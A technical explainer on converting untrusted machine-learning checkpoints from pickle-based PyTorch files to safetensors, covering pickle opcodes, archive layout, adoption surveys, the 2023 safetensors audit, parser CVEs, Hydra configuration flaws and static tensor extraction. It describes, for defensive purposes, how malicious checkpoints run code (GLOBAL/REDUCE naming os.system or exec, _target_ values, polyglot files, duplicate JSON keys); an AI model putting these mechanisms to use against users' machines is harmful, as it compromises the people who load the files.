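# Converting untrusted model checkpoints to non-executable formats inside an organisation

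## What a checkpoint file holds and why organisations convert it

A trained machine-learning model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Its developers save these to disk in a checkpoint, a file or set of files that sometimes also holds other objects left over from training. People share checkpoints through public sites, the largest of which is Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026.

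Many of these checkpoints use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Pickle is convenient because it can store almost any Python object, but it is unsafe for files from strangers because loading a pickle file can run code that the file's author chose. An organisation can deal with this danger by converting each checkpoint once, under controlled conditions, to a format that holds only arrays of numbers, and letting staff load only the converted copy. How easy the conversion is depends on what the checkpoint holds, and some hold much more than weights.

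### The pickle machine

A pickle file is a program whose instructions, called opcodes, rebuild a saved object. Unpickling the file runs the opcodes in an interpreter inside Python called the pickle machine. The interpreter works through them in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where it adds and removes items at the top.

*Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article by the security company Trail of Bits, traces a harmless program that builds a list containing the number 1, the text "2" and a dictionary that maps 3 to 4. The machine pushes an empty list, a marker, the 1, the "2", an empty dictionary, and then 3 and 4. The opcode SETITEM takes the top two items and adds them to the dictionary as a key and its value. APPENDS moves everything above the marker into the list, and STOP ends the program and returns the top item. The machine has no loops, conditional branches or arithmetic,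 so a program made only of opcodes like these can do nothing but build data.

Other opcodes act outside the pickle machine, on callables, which are Python functions or classes that a pickle program can import and invoke. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a scanner for pickled models, sorts the security-sensitive opcodes by whether they import something, invoke it or alter an existing object.

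| Opcodes | Effect |
|---|---|
| GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL | Import a callable by module and name, and push it on the stack |
| EXT1, EXT2, EXT4 | Import the callable that Python's extension registry lists under a given number |
| INST | Import a class and construct an object from it in one step |
| REDUCE | Take a callable and its arguments off the stack, call it, and push the result |
| OBJ, NEWOBJ, NEWOBJ_EX | Take a class and its arguments off the stack and construct an object |
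| BUILD | Restore saved state to an object, which can run the object's own `__setstate__` method |
| SETITEM, APPEND, ADDITEMS and their variants | Change the contents of an existing dictionary, list or set |

The GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes are enough to run any code. Pickle stores functions and classes by name, without their code, so the file's author has to pick from modules that the loading machine already has. This restricts the author little, because Python includes `exec` and `eval`, which run text as code, and `os.system`, which passes a command to the operating system. The documentation for Python's *pickle* module includes a one-line example that imports `os.system` and prints a greeting as it loads. Trail of Bits point out that importing a module can do harm even before any call, because Python executes the module's top-level code on import. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page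 shows how Python's `pickletools` module can list every opcode in a file without executing any of them.

The ability to call functions has legitimate uses. A class can define a method named `__reduce__`, which Python calls when it saves an instance. The method usually returns a tuple containing a callable, its arguments, and up to four optional items for the object's state and contents. Python writes the callable's name and arguments into the file, and REDUCE calls it with those arguments at load time. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a class whose `__reduce__` names a function that reads weights from disk. An attacker can define a class whose `__reduce__` names some other function, or can edit the opcodes directly. By default, the pickle machine does not check whether the named function is related to the saved object.

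### Inside a PyTorch archive

PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, saves with pickle by default. Its files usually end in `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin`, but since version 1.6 the function `torch.save` has written an uncompressed zip archive whatever the extension. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* gives the layout:

```
checkpoint.pth
├── data.pkl
├── byteorder
├── data/
│   ├── 0
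│   ├── 1
│   └── ...
└── version
```

The pickle program is `data.pkl`. `torch.save` stores most of the numbers separately under `data/`, with one file for each storage. A tensor is an array of numbers with a data type and a shape, and a storage is the block of raw bytes that one or more tensors are views of. PyTorch's developers give the example of a tensor holding the numbers 1 to 9 and a second tensor made of the even ones. Both use the same storage, so the archive contains it once. This arrangement can also waste space, because saving a five-number slice of a 999-number tensor writes all 999 numbers to disk. The two remaining entries are `byteorder`, which records the order in which the saving machine wrote each number's bytes, and `version`, which holds a version number for the loader.

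`data.pkl` points to the other parts of the checkpoint with persistent IDs, pickle's mechanism for referring to objects outside its own stream. The PyTorch loader uses each ID to find a storage, and a REDUCE opcode then calls a PyTorch function that builds a tensor backed by that storage. Even a harmless checkpoint therefore imports and invokes callables, so a defender cannot just reject every file that contains the opcodes for doing so. But a harmless checkpoint may need very few callables. Across 76 models from sentence-transformers, a library for turning text into vectors, Kellas and colleagues observed only five imported callables and two invoked ones.

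Some files don't follow this layout. Checkpoints saved by versions before 1.6 have an older structure, which `torch.load` still reads. Tensors from certain accelerator devices are stored in the pickle as arrays from NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, and in that case `data/` may be missing. A converter that assumes the zip layout will fail on both.

### State dicts and whole objects

The object that `data.pkl` rebuilds matters more for conversion than the packaging does. In the simple case, that object is a state dict, a dictionary from parameter names to tensors. PyTorch's example is a normalisation layer for three channels, whose state dict has five entries: a weight, a bias, a running mean, a running variance and a count of batches. The state dict doesn't describe what the layer computes, so whoever loads the file first builds the model from their own copy of the code and then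 fills in the numbers.

A whole-object checkpoint is a pickle of the model object itself. Pickle stores classes by name, so the file doesn't contain the model's code, and classes with the same names must exist on the machine that loads it. In older documentation, PyTorch's developers warn that this ties the file to particular classes and an exact directory structure, so it can break when someone reorganises the code. Their advice to save only the state dict is based on compatibility, not security.

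A checkpoint that holds a whole object is less secure because it needs a longer list of callables. Across 51 models from the YOLOv11 image-recognition library, Kellas and colleagues observed 63 imports and 11 invocations. PyTorch's restricted unpickler, a pickle loader that allows only listed callables, loaded none of the 51. `torch.load` has used this unpickler by default since version 2.6. For old checkpoints that contain a whole model, PyTorch's developers recommend switching the restriction off, but only if the source is trusted, so an organisation needs another way to use such a model from an untrusted source.

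Pickle is also used well beyond PyTorch. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) classifies the formats of five frameworks by whether a file holds a complete model or only weights, and by whether it represents the model as code or as data. It lists pickle as a format for both scikit-learn and XGBoost. The related joblib and cloudpickle modules are also common in scikit-learn, and XGBoost's developers recommend pickle for users who need to keep a model's training settings. Keras can also restore pickled code, in its legacy format or with its safe mode off. All the scikit-learn formats listed in the paper store complete models, so a converter for them has no state dict to fall back on.

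### The conversion pipeline and the threat model

Organisations usually convert checkpoints to safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022. A safetensors file consists of a JSON header describing the tensors, followed by their raw bytes. It contains no opcodes and cannot make its loader call a function.

A basic pipeline has six steps:

1. Fetch the checkpoint from its public source and record where it came from.
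2. Open it in a conversion worker, an isolated process or machine that exists only for this job.
3. Extract the tensors.
4. Write them to a new safetensors file.
5. Verify that the new tensors match the old ones.
6. Publish the result in an internal registry, from which staff load their models.

The second step needs isolation because conversion may be the only time the pickle program runs. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers at the security company HiddenLayer described a way to hijack Hugging Face's own conversion service in February 2024. The service was exposed to malicious pickle files because it opened submitted files with `torch.load`.

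The threat model follows Kellas and colleagues. The attacker controls the file and wants to run Python code on the victim's machine, either while the file loads or afterwards, for instance by overwriting a method of the loaded object with a harmful function. The organisation trusts the libraries it uses, such as PyTorch. Researchers have found pickled models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or open a remote shell for the attacker. Kellas and colleagues collected 82 malicious models and pickle programs from the site for their tests.

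They exclude two other dangers. One is tampering with the weights themselves, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave on certain inputs. Conversion doesn't address this either, since a faithful copy preserves any tampering. The other is denial of service, which an organisation should be more cautious about, because a worker that accepts untrusted files may well receive one that fills its memory or disk.

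Scanning is the main alternative to conversion. A scanner searches a pickle file for suspicious callables and classifies the file as malicious or harmless, but it can be wrong either way. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Kellas and colleagues found that another scanner, ModelScan, missed 9 of the 84 malicious models they tested. Conversion doesn't depend on this classification, because a converter keeps the tensors and discards the rest of the file, whether or not it is malicious.

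### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. The last measurement, in March 2025, covered 16,661 repositories. Of these, 44.9% contained pickle files and about 21% offered models only as pickle files. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

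Pickle-only repositories drew over 400 million downloads a month, and repositories with both pickle and safetensors files drew another 1.7 billion. The combined total has since become a standard figure. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of discrepancies between pickle implementations, cites a rise from 500 million monthly downloads to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. The combined total overstates the exposure, because someone who downloads from a mixed repository may never use the pickle file, so the 400 million is safer to quote. The survey also identified formats by file extension, which is only a proxy for content. Its percentages are approximate, since the survey paper elsewhere gives 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of the final sample.

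A newer survey by Qin and colleagues found pickle in a much smaller share of repositories, 929 of 10,023 (9.3%). It covered repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, again with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one included repositories of every age. The method of identification explains little of the gap, because Qin and colleagues checked the files for which Hugging Face had no scan result and ruled out only 580 of 10,125 suspected pickle files. Most publishers of new models have probably moved to other formats, while many older pickle files remain in use. Even among the new repositories, the most popular pickle-based model had 7.2 million downloads a month, and publishers of pickle-based models included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

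A model's popularity is a poor guide to its file format. Among 66,909 models, Wu and colleagues found safetensors somewhat more common in the most downloaded tenth than in the least downloaded four fifths, but the effect was small, and it was negligible when popularity was measured by likes. Fine-tuning can also reintroduce pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released these models in safetensors.

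### Adoption of safetensors and official advice

The study by Casey and colleagues, with data to August 2024, gives organisations little reason to wait for publishers to convert their own files. They followed 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that predated safetensors and were still active in 2024. Of the 418 commits that added safetensors files, 95.7% merged a proposal from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool, so few publishers had converted files themselves. Of the repositories that adopted the format, 98.7% kept their old PyTorch files beside the new ones, so a carelessly written script can still load the old ones.

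Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public repository, but the owner has to accept the result. Across 35,094 repositories, 83.5% of the tool's proposals were still open and only 13.9% had been merged, although the share merged rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. To find out why so few were merged, Casey and colleagues read the 27 proposals on which at least two people had commented. The main worry was whether the converted file was correct. Some developers reported corrupted files that crashed on loading or models that performed worse, and one got the base model's output instead of the refined model's. In a wider set of 418 discussions, many people asked how to load the format. One developer valued safetensors mainly for its faster loading rather than its security.

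Casey and colleagues take the complaints about changed behaviour as a sign that the format may affect the integrity of weights, but their evidence is too weak to show this. It consists of forum posts, with no comparison of tensors before and after conversion, and a mistake in the conversion would produce the same symptoms. One plausible cause, mentioned in one discussion, is that safetensors handles tied weights, where two parts of a model share the same numbers, differently from PyTorch. Whatever the cause, the practical lesson for an organisation running its own pipeline is to check the output before anyone relies on it.

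Government agencies now recommend non-executable formats. In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), part of the Australian Signals Directorate, published guidance on AI supply chains jointly with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies, which updated the guidance in March 2026, advise organisations to use non-executable weight formats or immutable graph formats (which also fix the model's computation in the file), to load models with weights-only settings, and to keep a registry of model versions that have passed verification and testing. They also recommend quarantining external datasets on isolated systems, and the same isolation suits the workers that convert checkpoints.

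The agencies write that such methods "rarely have significant downsides" compared with conventional serialisation and that organisations should use them where possible, but they give no figures. The claim is easy to believe for a plain state dict, which holds little besides tensors. It is harder to believe for the YOLOv11 models that PyTorch's restricted unpickler rejected, or for a scikit-learn model that exists only as a pickled object.

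## What it means for a model format to be non-executable

Loading a safetensors file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine", according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the format's project page. People who call a format non-executable usually mean something like this, but the promise combines three separate claims:

- The format claim: a valid file has no way to express code.
- The parser claim: the program that reads the file has no flaw that a malformed file can exploit.
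- The library claim: the software that uses the file's contents does not turn them into code.

The format claim is false for pickle by design but true for safetensors, as anyone can check by reading the safetensors specification. The parser and library claims are about software, so they can be true of one program but not of another that reads the same file.

### The safetensors specification

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation of the reference library, defines a safetensors file as having three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header as an unsigned 64-bit integer, with the least significant byte first. Next comes the header, written in JSON, a text format for nested data. The rest of the file is a single buffer of raw tensor bytes.

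The header is a dictionary with one entry per tensor. Each entry gives the tensor's data type (`dtype`), its shape and its `data_offsets`, which are the positions where its bytes begin and just after they end. Both are measured from the start of the buffer, not the file. The header may also contain a `__metadata__` entry for free-form notes, whose keys and values must all be strings.

Take a file with two tensors, a 2 × 3 weight matrix of 32-bit floating-point numbers and a bias of two 16-bit ones. Its header is:

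```json
{
  "linear.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 24]},
  "linear.bias": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [2], "data_offsets": [24, 28]}
}
```

The weight has six numbers of four bytes each, so it ends at offset 24. The bias starts there and takes up another four bytes. Hugging Face's library writes the header without line breaks or spaces, which makes it 134 bytes long, and then adds two spaces to reach a multiple of eight. The complete file has 172 bytes:

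| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 136, the length of the header with its padding |
| 8–143 | The header and two spaces |
| 144–167 | The six numbers of `linear.weight` |
| 168–171 | The two numbers of `linear.bias` |

Headers of real models differ only in length. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* gives an entry from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for a tensor of 768 32-bit numbers. Its offsets, 223,154,176 and 223,157,248, are 3,072 bytes apart, which matches 768 numbers of four bytes each. The page also has a short script that fetches a header from the web in two small requests, so an organisation can list a model's tensors and read its metadata before downloading any weights.

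Nothing in this structure refers to a function, but the format is less flexible as a result. A file can't contain custom objects, and its tensors must be packed row by row, so a program has to copy a view with gaps between its elements before saving it. Data types come from a fixed list, which has 20 entries in version 0.7.0 of the library, from 4-bit floating-point numbers to 64-bit integers.

The reference parser also checks that the header is consistent with the rest of the file. Its source code, Hugging Face's *tensor.rs*, works through these steps:

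1. Reject the file if the header is longer than 100,000,000 bytes or runs past the end of the file.
2. Decode the header as text and parse it as JSON.
3. Sort the tensors by offset, and check that each one begins exactly where the previous one ends.
4. Calculate each tensor's size from its shape and data type, stop if the arithmetic overflows, and compare the result with the offsets.
5. Check that the last tensor ends at the last byte of the file.

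The header size limit, usually given as 100 MB, stops an attacker from making the parser process enormous JSON. The rule about adjacent tensors prevents another kind of denial of service, in which many tensors share the same bytes and a small download could fill far more memory than its own size. One of the library's tests checks that the parser rejects a file in which ten tensors all point to the same 16 bytes. The same rule means that two parameter names can't point to the same bytes, so a converter needs a way to handle tied weights.

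The specification requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but the parser's check for this is commented out in version 0.7.0, so a stricter reader could reject a file that the reference library accepts. As of autumn 2026, version 0.7.0 made up 28.9% of downloads over the latest quarter, against 62.5% for version 0.8.0, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *safetensors*.

### What the 2023 audit found

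Several of these checks exist because of an audit that Hugging Face commissioned with the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI (EleutherAI, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*). Two consultants from Trail of Bits examined the safetensors library from 20 to 24 March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, none of high severity.

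The most notable flaw was that the safetensors parser didn't compare the tensors' offsets with the actual size of the file. If the file was too short, a program crashed when it tried to use the missing data. The parser also ignored any data after the last tensor, so an attacker could use that space to build a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. Dahlgren and colleagues made polyglots of safetensors with Keras, PDF, ZIP and TFRecords, a TensorFlow data format. They published the four files inside their report, which opens as both a PDF and a ZIP archive. In an organisation, one program could check a harmless safetensors model while another loads a backdoored Keras model from the same file.

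An attacker could also make a polyglot by choosing the file's first few bytes. Many programs recognise a format by these bytes, and in safetensors they hold the header length, which the attacker can set. The limit on header length rules out some of these polyglots, because some formats' opening bytes would be read as a length above the limit.

Another flaw was in the calculation of tensor sizes. The library is written in Rust, which by default doesn't check for integer overflow in release builds. A file could declare a shape so large that the product of its dimensions wrapped round to a small number that matched the offsets. The parser then accepted the file, and the program crashed later when it sliced the tensor.

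The JSON header caused a subtler problem, because the JSON standard doesn't specify how a parser should handle a key that occurs twice. Hugging Face's library rejects such a header, Python's built-in parser keeps the last value, and a popular Go parser uses the first. An attacker could therefore write a file that loads as different tensors in different programs, so that one team tests one model and another team runs a different one.

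By the auditors' count, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings by 26 April 2023, in some cases only with documentation or a warning.

| Finding | Severity | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Offsets not compared with the file's size | Medium | The parser rejects files with data left over |
| Overflow in size calculations | Medium | The parser checks the arithmetic |
| Too few tests with hostile input | Medium | More tests and more validation |
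| Slices not compared with the tensor's shape | Low | The library checks them |
| Duplicate JSON keys | Low | The documentation forbids them |
| No minimum versions for most Python dependencies | Low | The library specifies versions |
| Possible crash when writing metadata | Informational | The library returns an error |
| Zero-sized tensors allowed | Informational | Fixed, then reverted because PyTorch produces such tensors |
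| No check for infinity or NaN ("not a number") | Informational | The documentation mentions it |
| Conversion script can run code from a pickle file | Undetermined | The script warns the user and asks for confirmation |

A program that reads safetensors with another JSON parser may therefore still accept duplicate keys, and the reference library still loads tensors full of NaNs. The auditors also recommended starting the file with a fixed signature and a version number, and eventually replacing the JSON header with a binary one, but Hugging Face has kept a layout that begins with a length and a JSON dictionary.

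EleutherAI's conclusion that safetensors "is safe" is broader than the evidence. The audit found no way for an attacker to run code through the format or its parser. The core library has no `unsafe` code, which can bypass Rust's memory protections, so an access outside the buffer stops the program instead of corrupting its memory. But the audit was a week's work on one implementation as it stood in March 2023, and the auditors warn that their list of findings may be incomplete.

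### Parsers outside the reference library

Developers have since written their own readers for safetensors, some in languages without Rust's protections. The bug report *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* describes a flaw in one written in C. When a program requests a tensor's data, the reader checks where the tensor starts but not where it ends. A program that relies on the declared shape can then read past the end of the file's data. Trail of Bits found nearly the same mistake in the reference library almost three years earlier, but in C the consequences can be worse than a crash.

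Programs that read pickle checkpoints have had similar flaws, even when they refuse to call the functions that a file names. In January 2026, *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) described CVE-2026-24747, a flaw in PyTorch's restricted unpickler rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Even with the restriction on, a crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory and possibly run code without calling anything forbidden. The developers are still adding checks. Version 2.14, released in September, began to validate sparse tensors (which store only their non-zero elements) when the restricted unpickler loads them (PyTorch, 2026).

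A reader can have this problem even if it contains no Python. The image-generation library stable-diffusion.cpp reads PyTorch checkpoints with its own C++ parser. According to *CVE-2026-47749 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, the parser could treat the length of a piece of text as a negative number and then try to copy a huge amount of data into a small buffer.

Conversion also reduces the risk from bugs in safetensors parsers. The organisation's own software writes the safetensors file, so its offsets, sizes and JSON are well formed even if the attacker's original checkpoint was not. Only the conversion worker has to parse bytes that the attacker arranged. The attacker can still influence the names, shapes and values of the tensors, but does not directly control the file structure around them. For the same reason, an organisation should read and rewrite safetensors files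 that come from outside instead of copying them into its registry.

### When a library turns data into code

The library claim failed in three well-known projects. In January 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed vulnerabilities in NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building AI models; Uni2TS, Salesforce's library for forecasting time series; and FlexTok, a tool from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL that prepares images for AI models.

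All three used Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. Hydra's `instantiate` function creates an object from a set of configuration values, where `_target_` names the class and other values give the arguments. This makes it convenient to rebuild a model's components from a text file. The libraries' developers seem to have overlooked that `_target_` can name any callable, including Python's `exec`. Whoever wrote a model's metadata could therefore run code on the machine of anyone who loaded the model.

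GLOBAL and REDUCE give the author of a pickle file the same power, so the three libraries had in effect added pickle's main weakness to files meant to hold only data.

| Library | Source of the configuration | CVE | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | A YAML text file packed in the same archive as the weights | CVE-2025-23304 (high) | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS | `config.json`, next to the safetensors file | CVE-2026-22584 (high) | 31 July 2025 |
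| FlexTok | `config.json`, or `__metadata__` inside the safetensors file | None given by Unit 42 | June 2025 |

FlexTok is the clearest counterexample to the promise on the project page, because the instruction to run code could be in the safetensors file itself. The metadata field accepts only strings, and FlexTok's settings include lists, so the developers stored the settings as text in Python's notation. They read the text back with `ast.literal_eval` and passed the result to `instantiate`. `ast.literal_eval` builds simple Python values from text and can't run code, although hostile text can make it crash or use up memory. A file that exploited the call to `instantiate` would still have been valid under the safetensors specification, so checking the format would not have caught it.

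The attack on Uni2TS used `config.json`, a text file in the model's repository from which the library reads some of its settings, and did not involve the safetensors file. Converting only the weights leaves `config.json` unchanged. NeMo's archives contain either PyTorch or safetensors weights, and both kinds include a configuration file. The flaw had probably existed since at least 2020. In January 2026, more than 700 models on Hugging Face were in NeMo's format, including some of the most popular on the site.

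NVIDIA's fix is an example of a sound check. NeMo now searches the whole configuration for `_target_` values, including nested ones, and compares the beginning of each name with a list of trusted packages. Matching the beginning isn't enough, because a trusted module may have imported Python's `os` module, and a name that starts with the trusted module can then lead to `os.system`. NeMo therefore also imports each target and checks which class or module it actually belongs to. Salesforce and the FlexTok developers also added allow lists.

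The protection added to Hydra itself is weaker. Its developers added a warning to the documentation and a list of forbidden functions. Hydra checks the name in `_target_` against this list before importing anything. Unit 42 point out that an attacker can easily bypass the check by reaching a forbidden function under another name, and Hydra's developers acknowledge in the documentation that the list is not exhaustive. As of January 2026, no release included the list yet.

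The attack has been demonstrated, but Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used these flaws by December 2025. It is unclear how many other libraries have the same problem. In October 2025 Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face depend on. Almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way, but this is dangerous only if a library passes untrusted settings to `instantiate`. Unit 42 also mentions that researchers at JFrog found applications that handled safe formats carelessly and were open to older attacks, such as script injection in web pages and file names that lead outside the intended directory.

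An organisation can remove part of this risk during conversion by having the converter write its own `__metadata__`, or none, instead of copying the publisher's. The remaining configuration and the code that reads it each need their own review. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* recommends tracking the third-party libraries that load models, which matters here because all three fixes are in those libraries. A team using an old version of NeMo is still vulnerable even if its colleagues converted the weights carefully.

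### How other formats compare

Checkpoints can also be converted to formats other than Safetensors. The documentation of its reference library has a table that rates HDF5, SavedModel, ONNX and NumPy as safe, meaning that someone can use a random download without running arbitrary code. The author calls the table a "very personal and probably biased view", and its ratings mainly concern the format claim. The formats differ more when judged on all three claims. The parser column below gives only examples of known problems.

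| Format | Can a file express code? | Parser | What the loading software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors | No | Audited in 2023; a third-party C reader lacked a bounds check | FlexTok passed metadata to Hydra |
| GGUF | Not in its tensors, but its metadata can include a chat template | Mostly C++ code in llama.cpp, which had a memory flaw in a related loader in 2026 | Runs the chat template, if there is one |
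| ONNX | A graph of predefined operations, but no Python | Uses Protocol Buffers, a general binary encoding | Executes the graph; custom operations need separately installed code |
| NumPy (`.npy`, `.npz`) | Not in numeric arrays; arrays of Python objects contain pickle | `.npz` files can be zip bombs, which expand enormously when opened | Refuses arrays of objects unless the caller allows pickle |
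| Keras | Yes, some layers can contain Python code | The HDF5 library, used for older files, has had memory flaws | Restores this code in the legacy format or with safe mode off |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of TensorFlow operations | Uses Protocol Buffers | Executes the graph, which can include operations that read and write files |
| TorchScript | Yes, source code and pickle | Zip and pickle readers within PyTorch | Compiles and runs the code |

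GGUF, the format used by the language-model program llama.cpp, is the closest to safetensors, since it consists of tensors and descriptive metadata. Averlon's *CVE-2026-43629* describes a memory flaw in llama.cpp that could let an attacker run code. The flaw was in the loader for saved cache files, not the GGUF reader, but it is still a reason to keep llama.cpp up to date, because a single program often reads several kinds of file.

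A model file can carry code even when its container format is safe. Older Keras models use HDF5, a general format for scientific data that has no instructions for calling Python functions, but Keras stored code in it as data that the library could turn back into functions. The safetensors documentation also criticises HDF5 for having about 210,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 400 for safetensors. The safetensors figure is out of date, since the main source file alone had nearly 900 lines, excluding tests, in version 0.7.0, but a reviewer can still read all of it in a day.

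ONNX and SavedModel files describe a model's computation as well as its weights, so "non-executable" fits them less well. Software that runs the model carries out operations that the file's author chose, and the risk depends on what those operations can do. Most only multiply and add numbers, but a TensorFlow graph can also write a file, which could harm the machine without any Python code. An organisation that already has trusted code for the model therefore gets a stronger guarantee from a tensor-only format than from the immutable graph formats that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend.

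TorchScript, an older format that saves PyTorch models together with their code, is unsuitable as a conversion target. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TCHST 301* lists Python source files and pickle files among the contents of a TorchScript archive, and either kind can carry harmful code. PyTorch deprecated TorchScript in version 2.10, in January 2026, and recommends its newer export system instead. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that "Pytorch models are programs" and doesn't count the dangers of running an untrusted model as vulnerabilities in PyTorch.

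### Safetensors in PyTorch

On 8 April 2026 the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, took over Safetensors from Hugging Face, making the project more independent of the company that released it. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark, the code repository and the governance, while Hugging Face's two core maintainers still run the project day to day. The file format didn't change, so an organisation doesn't have to convert its checkpoints again.

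A safetensors file does not define a model's architecture. The code that defines and runs the model has to come from somewhere else, and the Unit 42 cases show what can go wrong with that code. Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) therefore goes too far when it credits the format with minimising risks "associated with model architectures and execution".

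Hugging Face also announced a plan to use safetensors inside PyTorch's core to save models. Part of this plan arrived in July, when PyTorch (2026) released version 2.13. `torch.load` can now open a safetensors file without the separate library, but the developers label the feature unstable, so its interface may change.

`torch.load` now detects a file's format automatically, which is convenient but makes code harder to review. A call to it used to indicate that a script read pickle, so an organisation could search its code for such calls, but the same call may now load a different format instead. An organisation that wants to keep pickle out has to control which files its staff can reach, as well as which functions they call.

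## Extracting tensors without running the pickle program

An organisation can convert most PyTorch checkpoints without running any code that their authors chose. A tensor's record in `data.pkl` gives its storage, position, shape and data type, which is all a converter needs to find the right bytes. Static extraction reads these records with a parser that never invokes the callables named in the file. Restricted unpickling invokes only callables on a list of permitted names. Static extraction requires less trust in the file, but restricted unpickling is easier to adopt because PyTorch already includes it.

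Most checkpoints need no more than this. Kellas and colleagues compared the callables in the pickle files of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories with PyTorch's list. In 84.6% of the repositories, every file used only callables on the list.

### Following one tensor

The tests for pt-loader, an open-source converter written in Rust, build a checkpoint small enough to follow by hand. It holds a single tensor, `layer.weight`, which is a 2 × 2 matrix of the numbers 1 to 4. In `data.pkl`, the tensor's name comes first, followed by the name of a PyTorch function, `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2`, and the values that the function needs:

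| Item | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Storage type | `torch.FloatStorage` | 32-bit floating-point numbers, four bytes each |
| Storage key | `"0"` | The bytes are in the archive's `data/0` |
| Device | `"cpu"` | The tensor was in ordinary memory; a converter can ignore this |
| Storage size | 4 | The storage holds four numbers |
| Offset | 0 | The tensor starts at the beginning of the storage |
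| Shape | (2, 2) | Two rows and two columns |
| Stride | (2, 1) | The next row is two numbers further on, the next column one |

When PyTorch loads the file, it calls the function with these values. A static parser treats the function's name only as a label, meaning that the values after it describe a tensor. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Open `data/0`, which has 16 bytes.
2. Multiply the offset by the size of a number to find where the tensor starts: 0 × 4 = byte 0.
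3. Multiply the dimensions by the size of a number to find its length: 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes.
4. Check that these bytes lie within the storage.
5. Check the stride. A 2 × 2 matrix packed row by row has the stride (2, 1), so the bytes are already in the order that safetensors requires.
6. Copy the bytes into the new file and write a header entry for them.

The resulting safetensors header is:

```json
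{"layer.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 2], "data_offsets": [0, 16]}}
```

Extraction is harder when a tensor has gaps between its elements. In PyTorch's example of the numbers 1 to 9 and the even ones, the shared storage holds nine 64-bit integers, or 72 bytes. The tensor of even numbers has an offset of 1, a length of 4 and a stride of 2, and each element's position follows from a simple formula:

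```
first byte of element i = element size × (offset + i × stride)
```

The four even numbers therefore start at bytes 8, 24, 40 and 56. A converter that ignored the stride would copy 32 consecutive bytes from byte 8 and get 2, 3, 4 and 5. The output would be a valid safetensors file with the right name, shape and data type but the wrong numbers. The same mistake would scramble a transposed matrix, because PyTorch can transpose a matrix by changing only its strides.

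### What pt-loader accepts and changes

pt-loader has a strict mode that rejects any tensor not packed row by row. With strict mode off, version 0.1.1 copies consecutive bytes regardless of the stride, so users should leave it on. The program accepts only zip archives, which rules out checkpoints from before PyTorch 1.6. It also rejects a storage that is shorter than `data.pkl` declares, a tensor that runs past the end of its storage, and anything over its size limits. One of its tests supplies a pickle program that names `os.system` and confirms that the conversion fails.

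The size limits don't fully protect the machine, because pt-loader checks the length of `data.pkl` only after unzipping it into memory. A small archive that expands enormously could exhaust the memory before the check runs, so the conversion worker needs its own memory limit.

The example in pt-loader 0.1.4's documentation converts `yolo26n.pt`, an image-recognition checkpoint, into `model.safetensors` and a descriptive text file, `model.yaml`. YOLO checkpoints are demanding to convert because they usually contain the whole model object. PyTorch's restricted unpickler rejected all 63 older YOLO models that Kellas and colleagues tried. pt-loader can handle such a file without the YOLO library because it never builds the object. It records each object's class name, arguments and saved state, and searches that record for tensors. `model.yaml` lists the class names, which gives a reviewer some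 idea of what else the checkpoint contained.

pt-loader 0.1.1 converts both kinds of 16-bit floating-point number to 32-bit ones. This preserves their values, since every 16-bit value has an exact 32-bit equivalent, but the tensors double in size and no longer match the originals byte for byte. pt-loader computes the tensor hashes (short fingerprints) in `model.yaml` after this conversion, so they can't be used to confirm a match with the originals. Tensors that share a storage each get their own copy, so tied weights become separate tensors with equal values. The program ignores the archive's `byteorder` entry, so it would misread a checkpoint from one of the rare machines that write the most significant byte first.

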